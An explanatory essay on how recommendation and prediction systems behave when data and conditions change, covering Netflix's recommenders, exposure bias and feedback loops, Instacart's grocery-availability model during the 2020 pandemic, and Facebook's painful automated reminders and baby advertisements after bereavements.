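Netflix uses many recommendation algorithms. On its homepage, one picks the video at the top, another orders the shows a member has already started, others fill rows with new suggestions, and another decides which rows appear. Steck and colleagues found that the best kind of model depended on the task.

In the simplest version of the job, the data form a table with a row for each member, a column for each video and a mark wherever the member has played the video. Almost every cell is blank. The standard older technique, matrix factorisation, gives each member and each video a short list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the first number stands for comedy and the second for horror. A member with (0.9, 0.1) and a film with (0.8, 0.3) get a score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The same member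 and a film with (0.1, 0.9) get 0.18. In practice, nobody chooses what the numbers stand for. Training adjusts them until the videos people played get high scores.

On this task, deep networks at first did little better than older models that engineers had tuned carefully. Steck and colleagues explain this by comparing recommendation with image recognition. An image network needs many layers to get from pixels to objects. A recommender already has the identity of every video, so it only needs to learn a good list of numbers for each member and each video, then combine the lists. Multiplying them directly is more efficient than training several layers to imitate multiplication. The best networks for this task had only one to three hidden layers.

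Networks did better on tasks where the order of viewing mattered. Netflix could treat a member's history as an unordered set when modeling long-term tastes, which are fairly stable. For some other tasks, it borrowed models from language processing, which predict the next video from the previous ones much as they would predict the next word of a sentence.

The team gained little from a more flexible formula alone, and the large gains came when it added other kinds of information that had been missing, such as the time. People play more children's videos in the afternoon and more horror films before Halloween. Engineers had usually divided time into blocks, such as days or weeks, and let the model learn a code for each block, but a model can't learn a code for a week that hasn't happened yet. Netflix instead gave one network the exact time of each past play and of the current request. On past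 data, this improved a measure of ranking quality by over 30 percentage points more than the blocks did.

The new input makes every request out-of-distribution in one respect, because the current time is always later than any time in the training data. The engineers didn't know how far ahead such a model could safely predict, and Netflix retrains it regularly so that it never has to predict very far.

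### Offline gains that disappeared online

Engineers call a test on held-out past data an offline test. In an online test, or A/B test, they randomly assign live users to two versions of a product and compare what the users do. Some of Netflix's deep models did much better than older ones offline but no better online, and in rare cases they did worse online.

Steck and colleagues attribute part of this to training models on the wrong target. Netflix wants members to be satisfied for years and keep paying, but that is slow and difficult to measure, so it trains models on plays and clicks. A simple model may be too crude for the difference to matter, but a deep network fits the target more closely, including the parts unrelated to satisfaction. In their words, if such a model is "given the wrong problem to solve, it will solve it more accurately". Small changes to the target's definition could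 also change the recommendations a great deal.

Another weakness of offline tests is that they can only credit a model for choices people had a chance to make. Suppose a new model's top recommendation is a film that a member would have loved, but the old system never showed it to her. There is no record of her playing it, so the test counts the recommendation as a mistake. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that such tests favour new recommenders that resemble the old one.

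### Exposure bias and how to correct it

A service might show film A to 900 visitors and film B to 100 others, and get 90 clicks on A and 15 on B. A model that learns from raw click counts will rank A far above B, even though only 10% of the people who saw A clicked on it, compared with 15% for B. This distortion is called exposure bias. It also affects Netflix's table, where a blank cell may mean that a member dislikes a video or that she has never come across it.

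The usual correction divides each click by the probability that the service shows that film. Film A's probability is 0.9, so its 90 clicks count as 90 / 0.9 = 100. Film B's probability is 0.1, so its 15 clicks count as 15 / 0.1 = 150. These totals estimate how many clicks each film would have received if the service had shown it to all 1,000 visitors. If a film's true click rate is c and the service shows it with probability p, the expected number of clicks per visitor is p × c, and dividing by p leaves c.

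So far we could have got the same ranking by comparing click rates. The weights become useful when the probabilities differ from person to person, as they do on any personalised service. Suppose that B is a horror film, that 200 of the visitors are horror fans, and that the same 1,000 showings break down like this:

| | Horror fans (200) | Other visitors (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Film A | 120 showings, 12 clicks | 780 showings, 78 clicks |
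| Film B | 80 showings, 14 clicks | 20 showings, 1 click |

The service showed B to fans with a probability of 0.4 and to other visitors with a probability of 0.025. Dividing the clicks by these probabilities estimates how many B would get if everyone saw it. The 14 clicks from fans become 14 / 0.4 = 35, and the 1 click from other visitors becomes 1 / 0.025 = 40, for a total of 75. The same calculation for A gives 20 + 80 = 100, so B would do worse than A. B's click rate of 15% was high only because the service had shown it mostly to fans. The best policy on these figures is to show B to fans and A to everyone else.

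More than half of B's total comes from one person. B's total would be 35 if she hadn't clicked, and 115, enough to beat A, if one more visitor like her had. Low probabilities make the estimate erratic in this way, and the method fails when the probability is zero. A film that the service never showed has no clicks to weight, and zero divided by zero is undefined, so nobody can calculate from the old records whether anyone would have liked it. This limit is serious because a recommender that always shows its top-scoring items gives every other item a probability of zero.

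Weighting also works less well with deep networks, according to Steck and colleagues. A very flexible network can fit heavily and lightly weighted examples equally closely, so changing the weights may hardly change the result.

Netflix therefore changed how it collects data. Some of its algorithms now add a little randomness to the recommendations and record the probability of each one. Members occasionally get a slightly worse suggestion, but with careful design the initial loss was too small to distinguish from ordinary noise in an online test, and the approach proved very effective. The company also trains recommenders on videos that members found through search. If the homepage keeps leaving out a film, people who want it will search for it, and the recommender can learn from those searches. This method doesn't require giving members worse suggestions, but engineers can't easily tell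 how much of the bias it removes, and it presumably helps least with films that nobody has heard of.

### Feedback loops

Exposure bias can last when each new model trains on the results of the previous one. In the first version of the example, if the service gives 900 showings every day to whichever film has more total clicks, A leads by 90 clicks to 15 after one day and by 900 to 150 after ten, even though visitors who see B are more likely to click.

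Some feedback loops correct the error. If the service divided each day's showings in proportion to the previous day's clicks, B's share would rise from 10% to 14%, then 20%, then 27%, and B would eventually get almost all the showings. Ranking by click rate would also put B first, but it can underrate new films. A film that 15% of people would click has a 44% chance of getting no clicks in its first five showings. If the service then drops it, its recorded click rate stays at zero.

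The Music Lab study of 2006, an experiment with real listeners, found something close to the first kind of loop. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) recounts that songs that started on the landing page got far more plays, largely regardless of quality, and that those plays made them even more visible.

Chaney and colleagues used a simulation to study what happens when a recommender goes through the loop many times. Their artificial community has 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items arrive in every round, and each user picks exactly one item that she hasn't had before. She picks the item with the highest value of

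(enjoyment she expects) × n^(−0.8),

where n is the item's place in her list of recommendations. For the tenth place the second factor is 0.16, so she will choose that item over the first only if she expects to enjoy it more than six times as much.

The simulation compared recommenders based on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices and matrix factorisation with a random one and an "ideal" one that had access to everyone's true tastes. Each system trained only once in one version and, in another, retrained every round on the choices it had influenced. Repeated training made users' choices more alike without making users better off. Users who got less enjoyment than others tended to be those whose choices had become most like other people's.

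The simulation shows that a loop can have these effects under these rules, but not how large they are at Netflix, where members get bored, change their minds and cancel. The result also depends on how we measure similarity, as Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) discovered by accident during a replication described in *Simulation as Experiment*. The measure takes pairs of users and divides the number of items both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Chaney and colleagues had paired each user with the one the algorithm currently rated as most similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true tastes, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code. Every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did under the original pairing, but when users were paired by true tastes, matrix factorisation and the recommender based on item attributes made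 them less alike than the ideal one did.

The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because the replication, which *T-RECS* (2021) also describes, averaged 400 runs of each model, while the original averaged ten. Both definitions are reasonable, but good recommendations should lead people with the same tastes to similar choices. Anyone who claims that recommenders make people too alike therefore needs a convincing standard for how alike they should be.

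### A live experiment on 8.5 million subscribers

Evidence from Netflix complicates the idea that better recommenders push everyone towards the same hits. In a 60-day holdback test in early 2025, the company kept one group of subscribers on its existing recommendation system while others received each improvement as engineers released it. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed the results for 8.56 million people.

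Subscribers with the updated system watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more different titles. Their viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, while the least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. The chance that two plays picked at random were of the same title, a measure of concentration, fell by 1.2%. The same measure for recommendations fell by 5.7%.

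Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests hits when it has too little information about a viewer's interest in anything else. A better algorithm needs fewer plays to find the audience for a moderately popular film. Better predictions help the least popular titles little, because these titles still have too few plays to learn from and too few people would rank them first.

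The gains in viewing held steady or grew over the 60 days. Subscribers also finished more titles and gave more thumbs up, though to a slightly smaller share of what they played. One possible reason is that they were trying titles they would otherwise have skipped.

This is much stronger evidence about Netflix than a simulation with 100 invented users. But all the researchers worked for the company, and the experiment was narrower than the simulation because it only compared an older recommender with a newer one. Both started with viewing habits and data from years of earlier recommendations, so the comparison can't measure the effects the feedback loop had already had.

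It also did not include a human editor. The closest available comparison is *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), which used a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate the effect of replacing the company's recommender. It estimated that going back to matrix factorisation would reduce engagement by 4%, and ranking by popularity would reduce it by 12%. A good editor would probably beat a popularity list, but one front page for everyone would still ignore differences between members. To find out how editors compare, a company has to run a randomised experiment, as a German news site did for 20 weeks.

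### Tests under distribution shift

Newer studies test recommenders on data that differ from the training data in a known way. The test data may have a different mix of popular and obscure items (popularity shift), come from a later period (temporal shift), or come from people who have seen a different selection of items (exposure shift).

In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested all three on language models that generate recommendations. Such models are commonly trained on pairs of items, one that a user chose and one that the user didn't, to make them more likely to produce the chosen item. They found that this training made a model recommend popular items even more and obscure ones even less. It can also teach shortcuts. For example, sales of fitness equipment and medical supplies rise together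 in a lockdown, and a model might go on linking the two afterwards. Their remedy sorts the training examples into clusters meant to represent different circumstances, then penalises the model for behaving differently across clusters.

On average, it beat the strongest rival by 22% under a popularity shift on Yelp reviews and by 24% under a temporal shift on film ratings. Under an exposure shift on book ratings, the gains ranged from 8% to 23%. These percentages are relative to very low scores. The share of users whose next choice appeared in the model's top ten was 1.53% on Yelp, against 1.02% for the best rival. For films it was 0.61% against 0.55%, and for books 0.64% against 0.59%. About 99 users in 100 would not have found their next choice in the list, partly because the model had to pick ten items from a whole catalogue and only one counted as correct.

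The exposure test is also the most artificial of the three, because it uses a synthetic version of the book data in which every user is assumed to have seen every book. The film test uses real changes over time, but only in old ratings, so it has the usual weaknesses of an offline test.

The same goes for *Large Language Model Enhanced Graph Invariant Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reports improvements on four public datasets. Its motivating example is a viewer who likes cartoons as a child, romances as a teenager and gangster films as an adult. This is concept shift, since the right recommendation for the same person changes. The method is meant to find lasting preferences, such as a liking for compelling stories, and uses a language model to delete accidental-looking links between people and films.

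Average accuracy is a poor guide to how quickly a recommender responds to a change in a user's tastes, because such changes are rare and barely affect the average. Bunescu (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite for Online Learning of Non-Stationary User Preferences*, tested eight algorithms on simulated users and on real book histories, using rules of thumb to mark when a reader's tastes had changed. Algorithms that predicted ratings well did not always keep up with changed tastes.

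The most realistic evidence comes from the shopping company Shopee. In *ELBO_TDS*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained models to rank products in its search results. They used the company's logs up to a certain day for training and a later day's logs for testing, so the shifts in the data were real. Many inputs, such as a product's recent click rate, fluctuate from day to day. The researchers made altered copies of the training examples by slightly raising or lowering such figures, hiding parts of people's shopping histories and blanking out some categories. They trained the network to produce similar internal codes for all copies of an example, while keeping enough detail to reconstruct the original.

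The offline gains were small. The chance that the model would rank a product someone clicked above one they didn't rose from 79.8% to 80.4%, and the same measure for purchases rose from 89.2% to 89.3%. Three established methods that look for patterns that hold across periods scored about 78% on the click measure, worse than ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues and Liang and colleagues build on a similar idea, so this is a reason for caution about the results on public datasets.

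In a two-week online test, the new method raised the value of sales per user by 2.33%. A tiny offline gain came with a commercially important online one, the reverse of what Netflix had seen with some of its deep networks. When a big promotion began during the test, the ordinary model's accuracy dropped sharply, even though Shopee regularly updates its models on new data. The new model's accuracy dropped less and recovered faster. The 2.33% gain is an average over the two weeks and might have been smaller without the promotion. The altered copies also imitate fluctuations that Shopee had already seen in its logs, so they would help less with a change like the one Instacart faced at the start of the pandemic.

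### When accurate predictions make people bored

In all these tests, a better prediction of people's next choice counts as an improvement. Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, published an economic model in 2026 in which better predictions can make people worse off. Knight's summary, *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026), starts from the assumption that people need several exposures to an unfamiliar style of music or film before they like it, and that they tire of it after too many. The model also assumes that a platform largely controls what people encounter and chooses items for the engagement they bring.

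An invented example shows how a short test can mislead. Suppose a listener gets 5 units of enjoyment from her usual style of music in the first month, and half a unit less each month after that if she hears nothing else. A new style gives her 2 units in the first month, then 4, 6 and 8. The usual style is ahead by 5 to 2 after one month and by 13.5 to 12 in total after three. The new style overtakes it only in the fourth month, when the totals are 20 to 17. A platform that tests for only a few weeks will drop the new style every time, even though its measurements are correct.

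Knight analyses two kinds of platform. One accounts for how familiarity works but plans only for the short term, like the platform in the example. The other treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality and ignores the effect of its own recommendations on people's tastes. This second platform plays a good song until listeners are sick of it, and plays an unfamiliar one too few times for anyone to learn to like it. It can still forecast extremely accurately how people will react to the recommendations it keeps making. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Retraining on fresh data would not help, because those data come from the same behaviour and match the forecasts.

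In this model, some prediction error can improve listeners' long-run enjoyment. Mistakes give listeners a break from overplayed songs and let them hear unfamiliar ones more often. Errors beyond a moderate level do more harm than good, and a platform could also add variety on purpose. Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that the conclusion rests on mathematical proofs and 1,000 simulation runs, with no human participants. Salvador (2026) stresses in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that the model is a theory and doesn't establish that Netflix or Spotify is making its service stale.

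The Netflix holdback test offers some evidence against the idea that better algorithms narrow what people watch, since the newer recommender led them to play a larger number of different titles. But the test lasted only 60 days, and Knight thinks tastes develop over years. A viewer can also watch many different titles in one familiar style. A proper test might spend years comparing people who get algorithmic playlists with people who get playlists made by humans.

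Human curators might not do better. Knight's main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took two decades to become the best-selling music in America. He argues that an algorithm would have dropped it after weak early results. But by his own account, the people who ran radio stations also avoided it for years. It survived because listeners could hear it at parties, where neither a radio programmer nor an algorithm chose the music.

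## Instacart: grocery predictions in the first weeks of the pandemic

Musical tastes change over years, so a music recommender can ignore the change for a long time and still look accurate. Grocery supplies changed much faster in March 2020, when North American supermarket shelves emptied within days. The grocery delivery company Instacart saw the effect on its orders almost at once. Its customers order through an app, and contract workers called shoppers collect the goods from ordinary supermarkets. Instacart owns none of the stock, so it has to predict what those supermarkets have on their shelves.

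### Learning from "found" and "not found"

According to Instacart, supermarkets told it what they had in stock only about once a day, and a busy store can sell out of lemons by noon. The company therefore trained a model on records from its shoppers, who either scan an item into the cart or mark it "not found". Every ordered item becomes a training example with a yes-or-no outcome. According to an early company post, reproduced in Best Practice AI's *Instacart predicts availability of 200 million grocery items every 30 minutes*, some "not found" items are in the store after all. For example, the staff may have moved the crisps next to the salsa. Instacart wanted the model to predict these cases too, since the customer doesn't get the item either way.

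The model estimates how likely a shopper is to find a given product in a given store. *Predictive Inventory Availability* (Rao, Prasad and Stanley, 2019), an Instacart patent application, lists possible inputs: the time of day, the day of the week, the aisle, the product's popularity, and the time since a shopper last found it or failed to find it.

Instacart's prediction system at the time almost certainly did not use deep learning. In 2023 Instacart wrote that its new system, like the previous one, used XGBoost, a program for building gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a shopper found the item in the past two days, and bases its prediction on the training examples with the same answers. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

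The app used the predicted probability that an item was in stock to decide what to show customers, who never saw the probability itself. If it was low, the app asked them to choose a replacement in advance, and if it was very low, the app could hide the item. Customers ordered items that never came when the prediction was too high, and they probably never knew about items they could have bought that the app hid because the prediction was too low.

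### From 93% to 61%

Starting in mid-March 2020, Instacart's main measure of its grocery predictions fell from 93% to 61%, as Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*. By 9 June it had recovered to about 85%. If these figures are the share of ordered items that shoppers found, the number missing from a 20-item order rose from one or two to about eight.

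Vanian describes the measure as accuracy, but the figures are probably for the "found rate", the share of items that are on the shelf where they should be. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Instacart’s Frantic Dash From Grocery App to Essential Service* gives nearly the same numbers for the found rate: usually above 90%, 60% in late March and about 75% in May. Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* later quoted Mark Schaaf, the chief technology officer, saying that the rate was above 90% again.

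The found rate is a poor measure of a model's accuracy. If the model gives toilet paper a 20% chance of being found and shoppers find it 20% of the time, the prediction is accurate, but orders for toilet paper still lower the found rate. Hiding scarce items raises the rate without improving the predictions. Suppose customers order 60 ordinary items, of which shoppers find 90%, and 40 scarce items, of which they find 20%. The found rate is 62%. If the app hides the scarce items, the rate rises to 90%, but customers can no longer order the eight scarce items that shoppers would have found.

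So part of the drop came from empty shelves, and part of the recovery came from fuller shelves and a more cautious app. But the predictions also got worse. In 2023, Instacart said that its model had struggled to keep up and that the gap between predicted and actual availability had grown.

### Which kind of shift it was

Customers ordered a different mix of goods, which is covariate shift. By mid-February, Instacart's managers had noticed surges in demand for toilet paper, powdered milk and canned vegetables, first at warehouse stores such as Costco and a week later at ordinary supermarkets.

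An invented example shows how little a change in the mix of items ordered could explain by itself. Suppose scarce goods made up 10% of ordered items before the pandemic, and shoppers found 84% of them and 94% of everything else, for an overall found rate of 93%. If scarce goods grew to 30% of ordered items and nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall only to 91%. Even if customers ordered only scarce goods, it would be 84%. For the rate to fall to 61%, shoppers must become less likely to find the same product. For example, with scarce goods at 30% of ordered items, they might find 19% of scarce goods and 79% of the rest.

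In March, the same inputs began to predict different outcomes, which is called concept shift. Before then, if a shopper had found toilet paper at a store on Monday, it was very likely to be in stock at ten on Tuesday, but this was no longer true. Similarly, a "not found" mark in a normal month often meant that the shelf would be empty until the next delivery, but in March it could mean that the product would be gone for weeks.

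Much of this concept shift came from missing inputs. None of the inputs listed above would show that a governor had just ordered people to stay home, that a store had started rationing flour, or that it opened two hours later. But adding a lockdown column in early March would hardly have helped, because it would have been blank in every past record, as the broken leg was in Professor Glotz's records.

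### The repairs

Instacart's engineers cut the amount of historical data they trained on. Vanian reports that they went from several weeks of data to at most ten days, while Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview with Schaaf, says the company went from 30 days to a week, and sometimes to three days. The accounts may differ because the team tried several lengths.

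The engineers also began scoring items every hour, instead of every three hours by Vanian's account or every two by VentureBeat's. Scoring more often applies the same learned rule to newer inputs, so predictions reflect sooner that a shopper has just found an empty shelf. But without retraining, the rule can still be out of date. The engineers also retuned the model's settings, such as how many trees it uses, because settings that suit a month of calm data can make a model fit chance patterns in a week of chaotic data.

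Instacart built a tool that let retailers supply one of the missing facts, their purchase limits. It put these limits into its apps for customers and shoppers, covering more than 350 retailers and 25,000 stores. A customer could then no longer order six packs of toilet paper from a store that sold one per person. The app also labelled items that were likely to be out of stock and removed others from search results, so some people looking for baking yeast in early April found none listed.

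Schaaf said that Instacart had a habit of testing everything, but in March had to balance this against features it knew "in our gut" were right. In late 2019, the company had begun developing an option to have groceries left at the door. When the pandemic began and more and more customers in the test groups chose this option, Instacart cut the experiment short and launched it nationwide. This was sensible, because the company could have learned little from any January results about what people wanted from a delivery in late March.

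Instacart has not published how much each repair contributed, and supermarkets were restocking at the same time. Conditions also kept changing, and in the week before Vanian's article, protests over the killing of George Floyd affected which stores were open and what they had on their shelves.

### How much history to keep

Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine learning director, told Vanian that the company had to balance the amount of data it used against how recent the data was. A simple calculation illustrates how the best balance changes in a crisis, though it is not Instacart's method.

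Suppose we estimate the chance of finding an item by averaging the marks from the last w days, with n marks a day. If v is the variance of a single mark, the average has a variance of v/(nw), which is the error due to chance. There is also an error due to delay. If the true chance moves by d a day, the estimate lags behind by about dw/2, because the marks are on average w/2 days old. Squaring the lag and adding the variance gives

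expected squared error ≈ v/(nw) + d²w²/4.

A longer window reduces the error due to chance and increases the error due to delay. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best window:

w = ∛(2v / (nd²)).

Take v = 0.25, which is right for an item found half the time, and n = 20. If the true chance drifts by 0.1 percentage points a day (d = 0.001), the best window is about 29 days. If it drifts by a full point a day (d = 0.01), the best window is about 6 days. The typical error, meaning the square root of the expected squared error, is then as follows:

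| Drift per day | 29-day window | 6-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 1 point | 14.6 points | 5.5 points |

Using the short window in calm times adds about 2 points of error, while using the long one in a crisis adds about 9. A long window does even worse after a sudden change. If the chance of finding flour falls overnight from 95% to 30%, a 30-day average is still 82% six days later.

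For rarely ordered products, no window works well in a crisis. If a product gets one mark every ten days and the drift is one point a day, the best window is 37 days. That window contains about four marks, and the typical error is 32 points.

Training on a longer period can work better, even in a pandemic. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) describes a model at DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals. The model also used boosted trees, and predicted the number of orders in each area for every half hour so that enough couriers would be available. The old version, trained on eight weeks of data, badly underestimated demand once restaurants closed their dining rooms. Using less data from before the pandemic, or less from its chaotic early phase, made little difference or made the predictions worse. Training on a whole year improved them significantly.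 After the team also made several other changes, such as giving the model the day of the week instead of a raw date, its predictions fell within the target range 95% of the time in a three-week test, up from 67%.

The likely reason is that DoorDash's model received recent demand as an input, such as the number of orders 14 days earlier. The model could still learn from old examples how Fridays compare with other days, while the input showed how busy things were now. Instacart's model also had fresh inputs, but the meaning of an empty shelf had changed, so the model learned the wrong response from old examples. A company can't easily know in advance which situation it is in. Cai reports that several of the team's most promising ideas failed in testing.

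### The real-time system

The system Instacart described in July 2023 starts with a general score, which is the found rate in the most local and recent data that contain enough marks. Those data might come from one store over the past seven days for organic bananas, but from every store in the country over 180 days for a product that people rarely buy. A boosted-tree model then estimates how far availability has recently moved from this baseline.

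For items that a shopper has looked for in the past ten hours, the system also uses whether the item was found on the latest search and how long the store usually takes to restock it. If a shopper finds no milk at nine, and the store has refilled that shelf within four hours about half the time in the past, the chance of finding milk at one is about even. Only about 1% of items have been looked for that recently, so Instacart scores most of the others once a day, which has cut its computing costs by about 80%. Shu and Khanna write in *Lessons Learned* that new information now changes a score within seconds instead of a couple of hours.

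The system can also score the same item differently for different purposes. Previously, a customer ordering at night for the next morning might have seen an item marked out of stock even though the store would restock it before opening. Now the app can show her the prediction for the morning, while a shopper choosing a store that night gets the current prediction.

The training data still have exposure bias, as Netflix's do. Once the app hides flour, nobody orders it, so no shopper marks it "found" when it comes back. Prescott, in *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture*, says that the company refreshes all scores several times a day partly so that hidden items can return. Rao and colleagues had proposed sending shoppers to check items whose predictions were uncertain. In 2025 Instacart announced that it would pay some shoppers to film the shelves, aisle by aisle, so that software could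 identify what was missing (Danker, *Introducing Store View and Second Store Check*). The videos give the company information about products that nobody has ordered.

### Fraud alerts and share prices

Fraud detection was in some ways more exposed, because many fraud tools look for spending that doesn't fit a customer's usual pattern, and Visa pointed out that most spending during the pandemic didn't fit. False alarms rose as a result. American Express had planned to finish a new fraud model, also built from boosted trees, by March 2020. Tech Brew (2021) reports that many of the model's assumptions stopped making sense when spending suddenly changed, and that it didn't reach all 112 million cards until January 2021.

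The investment firm Renaissance Technologies ran into trouble when its models adjusted to the shock. It told clients that the models had "overcompensated", leaving its funds with too little protection against falling share prices in March and too much during the recovery (BNN Bloomberg, 2020). One fund lost 14% in the first quarter, while the market fell almost 20%, according to BNN Bloomberg. By the end of October the fund was down about 20% for the year, although the market had risen strongly since April. An investor told Institutional Investor that this fund holds shares for six months to a year. Instacart, by contrast, learns within hours whether an item was in stock, so a model that overreacts can correct itself within days. Some models trained on past data still did well in the pandemic. Renaissance's Medallion fund, which is closed to outsiders, gained 76% that year.

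Many banks also seem to have coped. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* surveyed 26 banks, and Finextra reports that over a third said the pandemic had hurt their models' performance.

### People were surprised too

Hollister's *Here's how to check in on your AI system* argues that people also struggled in the pandemic but usually deal better with new situations than models do. The pandemic may still seem an unfair test of the models, since few people expected it, and no one has published a comparison of human and model predictions for the same shelves in March 2020.

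Their main advantage was knowing the reason. Before any shopper had failed to find toilet paper, anyone who heard that schools were closing could guess that it would run out and apply that guess to every store in the state. The model had to learn about the shortage from shoppers' failed searches. Pressman (2020) reports in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* that human stylists at the clothing company Stitch Fix had to fill a similar gap while its algorithms lagged behind.

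But knowing the reason was not enough to produce hundreds of millions of predictions an hour. The found rate collapsed even though Instacart's managers had noticed the odd demand a month earlier. People also found details harder to predict. A shortage of hand sanitiser was easy to foresee, but fewer people would have guessed that yeast would be next, or which stores would still have some on a Thursday afternoon.

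Some errors could have been avoided without foresight. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the app repeatedly suggested printer paper to people looking for Cottonelle, a brand of toilet paper. A separate model chose replacements based mainly on what customers had accepted before, and partly on product names and categories. Probably all the usual substitutes had sold out too, and the model still had to rank something first. A shopper in the aisle would have told the customer that there was nothing suitable.

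Besides predicting, people could ask a supermarket about its rationing rules or stop promising deliveries they couldn't make. Instacart's later system lets them act quickly on what they know by changing the minimum score an item needs before customers can order it. During a shortage of baby formula, the team adjusted this minimum for formula alone, without retraining the model or affecting other products. DoorDash adds human estimates to its forecasts because some events are too rare to build into a model.

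Instacart has since automated part of this work. Software monitors the found rate, orders and returning customers for each group of products or stores, and recommends new thresholds. In a new kind of shortage, it could still recommend a change only after shoppers had failed to find the goods, while an employee who had read that a factory was closing could change the threshold the same morning.

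## Facebook: cheerful reminders and baby advertisements after a death

Facebook often gets no record of its mistake when it shows people something painful, because a person in distress may close the page without reporting it. Instacart, by contrast, had a record of its wrong prediction within hours when a supermarket ran out of flour, because a shopper marked the flour "not found".

### A photograph chosen by likes

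Eric Meyer, an American web designer, lost his six-year-old daughter, Rebecca, to brain cancer in June 2014. That December, Facebook was promoting Year in Review, a feature that gathered a person's photographs from the past year into an album to share. Its default caption was "It's been a great year! Thanks for being a part of it." Meyer chose not to make an album. On 24 December Facebook put an advertisement for the feature in his feed anyway, as Meyer (2014) recounts in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*. It showed Rebecca's face on a party background, with the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" Facebook kept showing him the advertisement with new festive backgrounds.

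*Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (Shalby, 2014) reports that Year in Review chose posts by the response they had drawn. Such a rule only needs to count likes and comments and pick the posts with the most. Friends also click "like" to show sympathy, so a photograph of a child who has died can easily get more likes than holiday pictures. Meyer pointed out that code can't easily distinguish between pictures that get many likes because they are funny, astounding or heartbreaking.

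Neither account mentions a learned model, so the episode is not evidence about deep networks. A network trained to predict likes might well have picked the same photograph. Likes were the wrong target, and Rebecca's death was missing from the inputs, like Professor Glotz's broken leg.

Readers' comments on Meyer's post about their own albums show why a better rule would have been hard to write. One reader proposed skipping any picture if at least a tenth of its comments contained words such as "sorry" or "condolences". That would probably catch many photographs of people who had died. But another reader's album showed him with his wife and a man they had met on holiday, and she had since left him for that man. Nobody would have written condolences under that picture when he posted it. A third reader had the opposite complaint. Her mother had died in February, but the album started in the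 spring and she couldn't add the earlier months.

A friend choosing the pictures would have known about Rebecca, but people following a routine can make the same mistake as software. One of Meyer's readers lost a daughter at birth, before social media existed. Weeks later, she received portraits of the baby in the mail. The hospital's photography company had taken them without asking her, and an employee told her on the phone that they were a gift.

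### Meyer's two fixes and Facebook's response

Meyer proposed two changes, neither of which requires software that can recognise grief. Facebook should not fill in a picture until it was sure the user wanted to see pictures from that year. It should also ask people whether they would like a preview, let them say no, and then ask whether to try again later or never.

Jonathan Gheller, who managed the product, apologised to Meyer by email before newspapers reported the story. He told the Washington Post that the feature had been "awesome for a lot of people" but had brought Meyer grief. SorryWatch, a blog about apologies, reports that he promised to consider both suggestions for the following year.

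Many commenters blamed young programmers who had never suffered. Meyer (2014), in *Well, That Escalated Quickly*, rejected this explanation and apologised to Gheller's team for the uproar. ThinkUp, a small service that sent people reports on their social media use, had just cheerfully told him that people loved his most popular link, which was to Rebecca's obituary. Meyer knew ThinkUp's two founders and thought them among the most caring people he had met, but they had written a message that suited a popular link in most cases and had not planned for the exceptions.

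In the spring of 2015, Meyer met Facebook's design and content teams. In *A “Year in Review” Review*, Meyer (2015) praises the next edition of Year in Review as more respectful and careful, and sees the same improvement in On This Day, which reminds people of old posts. He describes mainly changes in tone. A calmer message makes a painful photograph less jarring, but doesn't stop it from appearing unexpectedly.

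### Baby advertisements after a stillbirth

Gillian Brockell, a video editor at the Washington Post, gave birth to a stillborn son on 1 December 2018. Ten days later she published an open letter to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and the credit-reporting company Experian, which GeekWire (2018) and many other outlets reprinted. When she came home from hospital, she still saw the same advertisements for maternity clothes and nursery goods on her phone.

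She tried to correct them by clicking "I don't want to see this ad" and giving the reason "It's not relevant to me". Advertisements for nursing bras, sleep-training DVDs and strollers followed. "It seemed what it learned was that I had delivered," she told BuzzFeed News for *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*. Experian then emailed her an invitation to finish registering her child for lifetime credit tracking, though she had never started the registration.

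Facebook's head of advertising, Rob Goldman, apologised to Brockell and pointed her to a setting that hid advertisements about parenting. She found the setting needlessly complicated and saw an advertisement for adoption services even after using it, according to Silicon Republic's *Bereaved mother criticises tech firms over targeted baby ads* (2018). Two months earlier, Anna England-Kerr, a British woman whose daughter had died, had complained that she was still getting advertisements for cots after four months and that changing her settings made no difference. Facebook said a bug had caused England-Kerr's problem.

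Year in Review apparently followed a simple rule, but it is less clear what kind of system showed Brockell the stroller advertisements. Facebook used learned models to predict who would respond to an advertisement. Advertisers could also choose an audience by category or upload lists of their own customers, and outsiders can't tell which of these methods was responsible. Brockell's belief that the system had inferred a live birth is plausible, but Facebook did not confirm it.

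### Why a loss leaves so little trace

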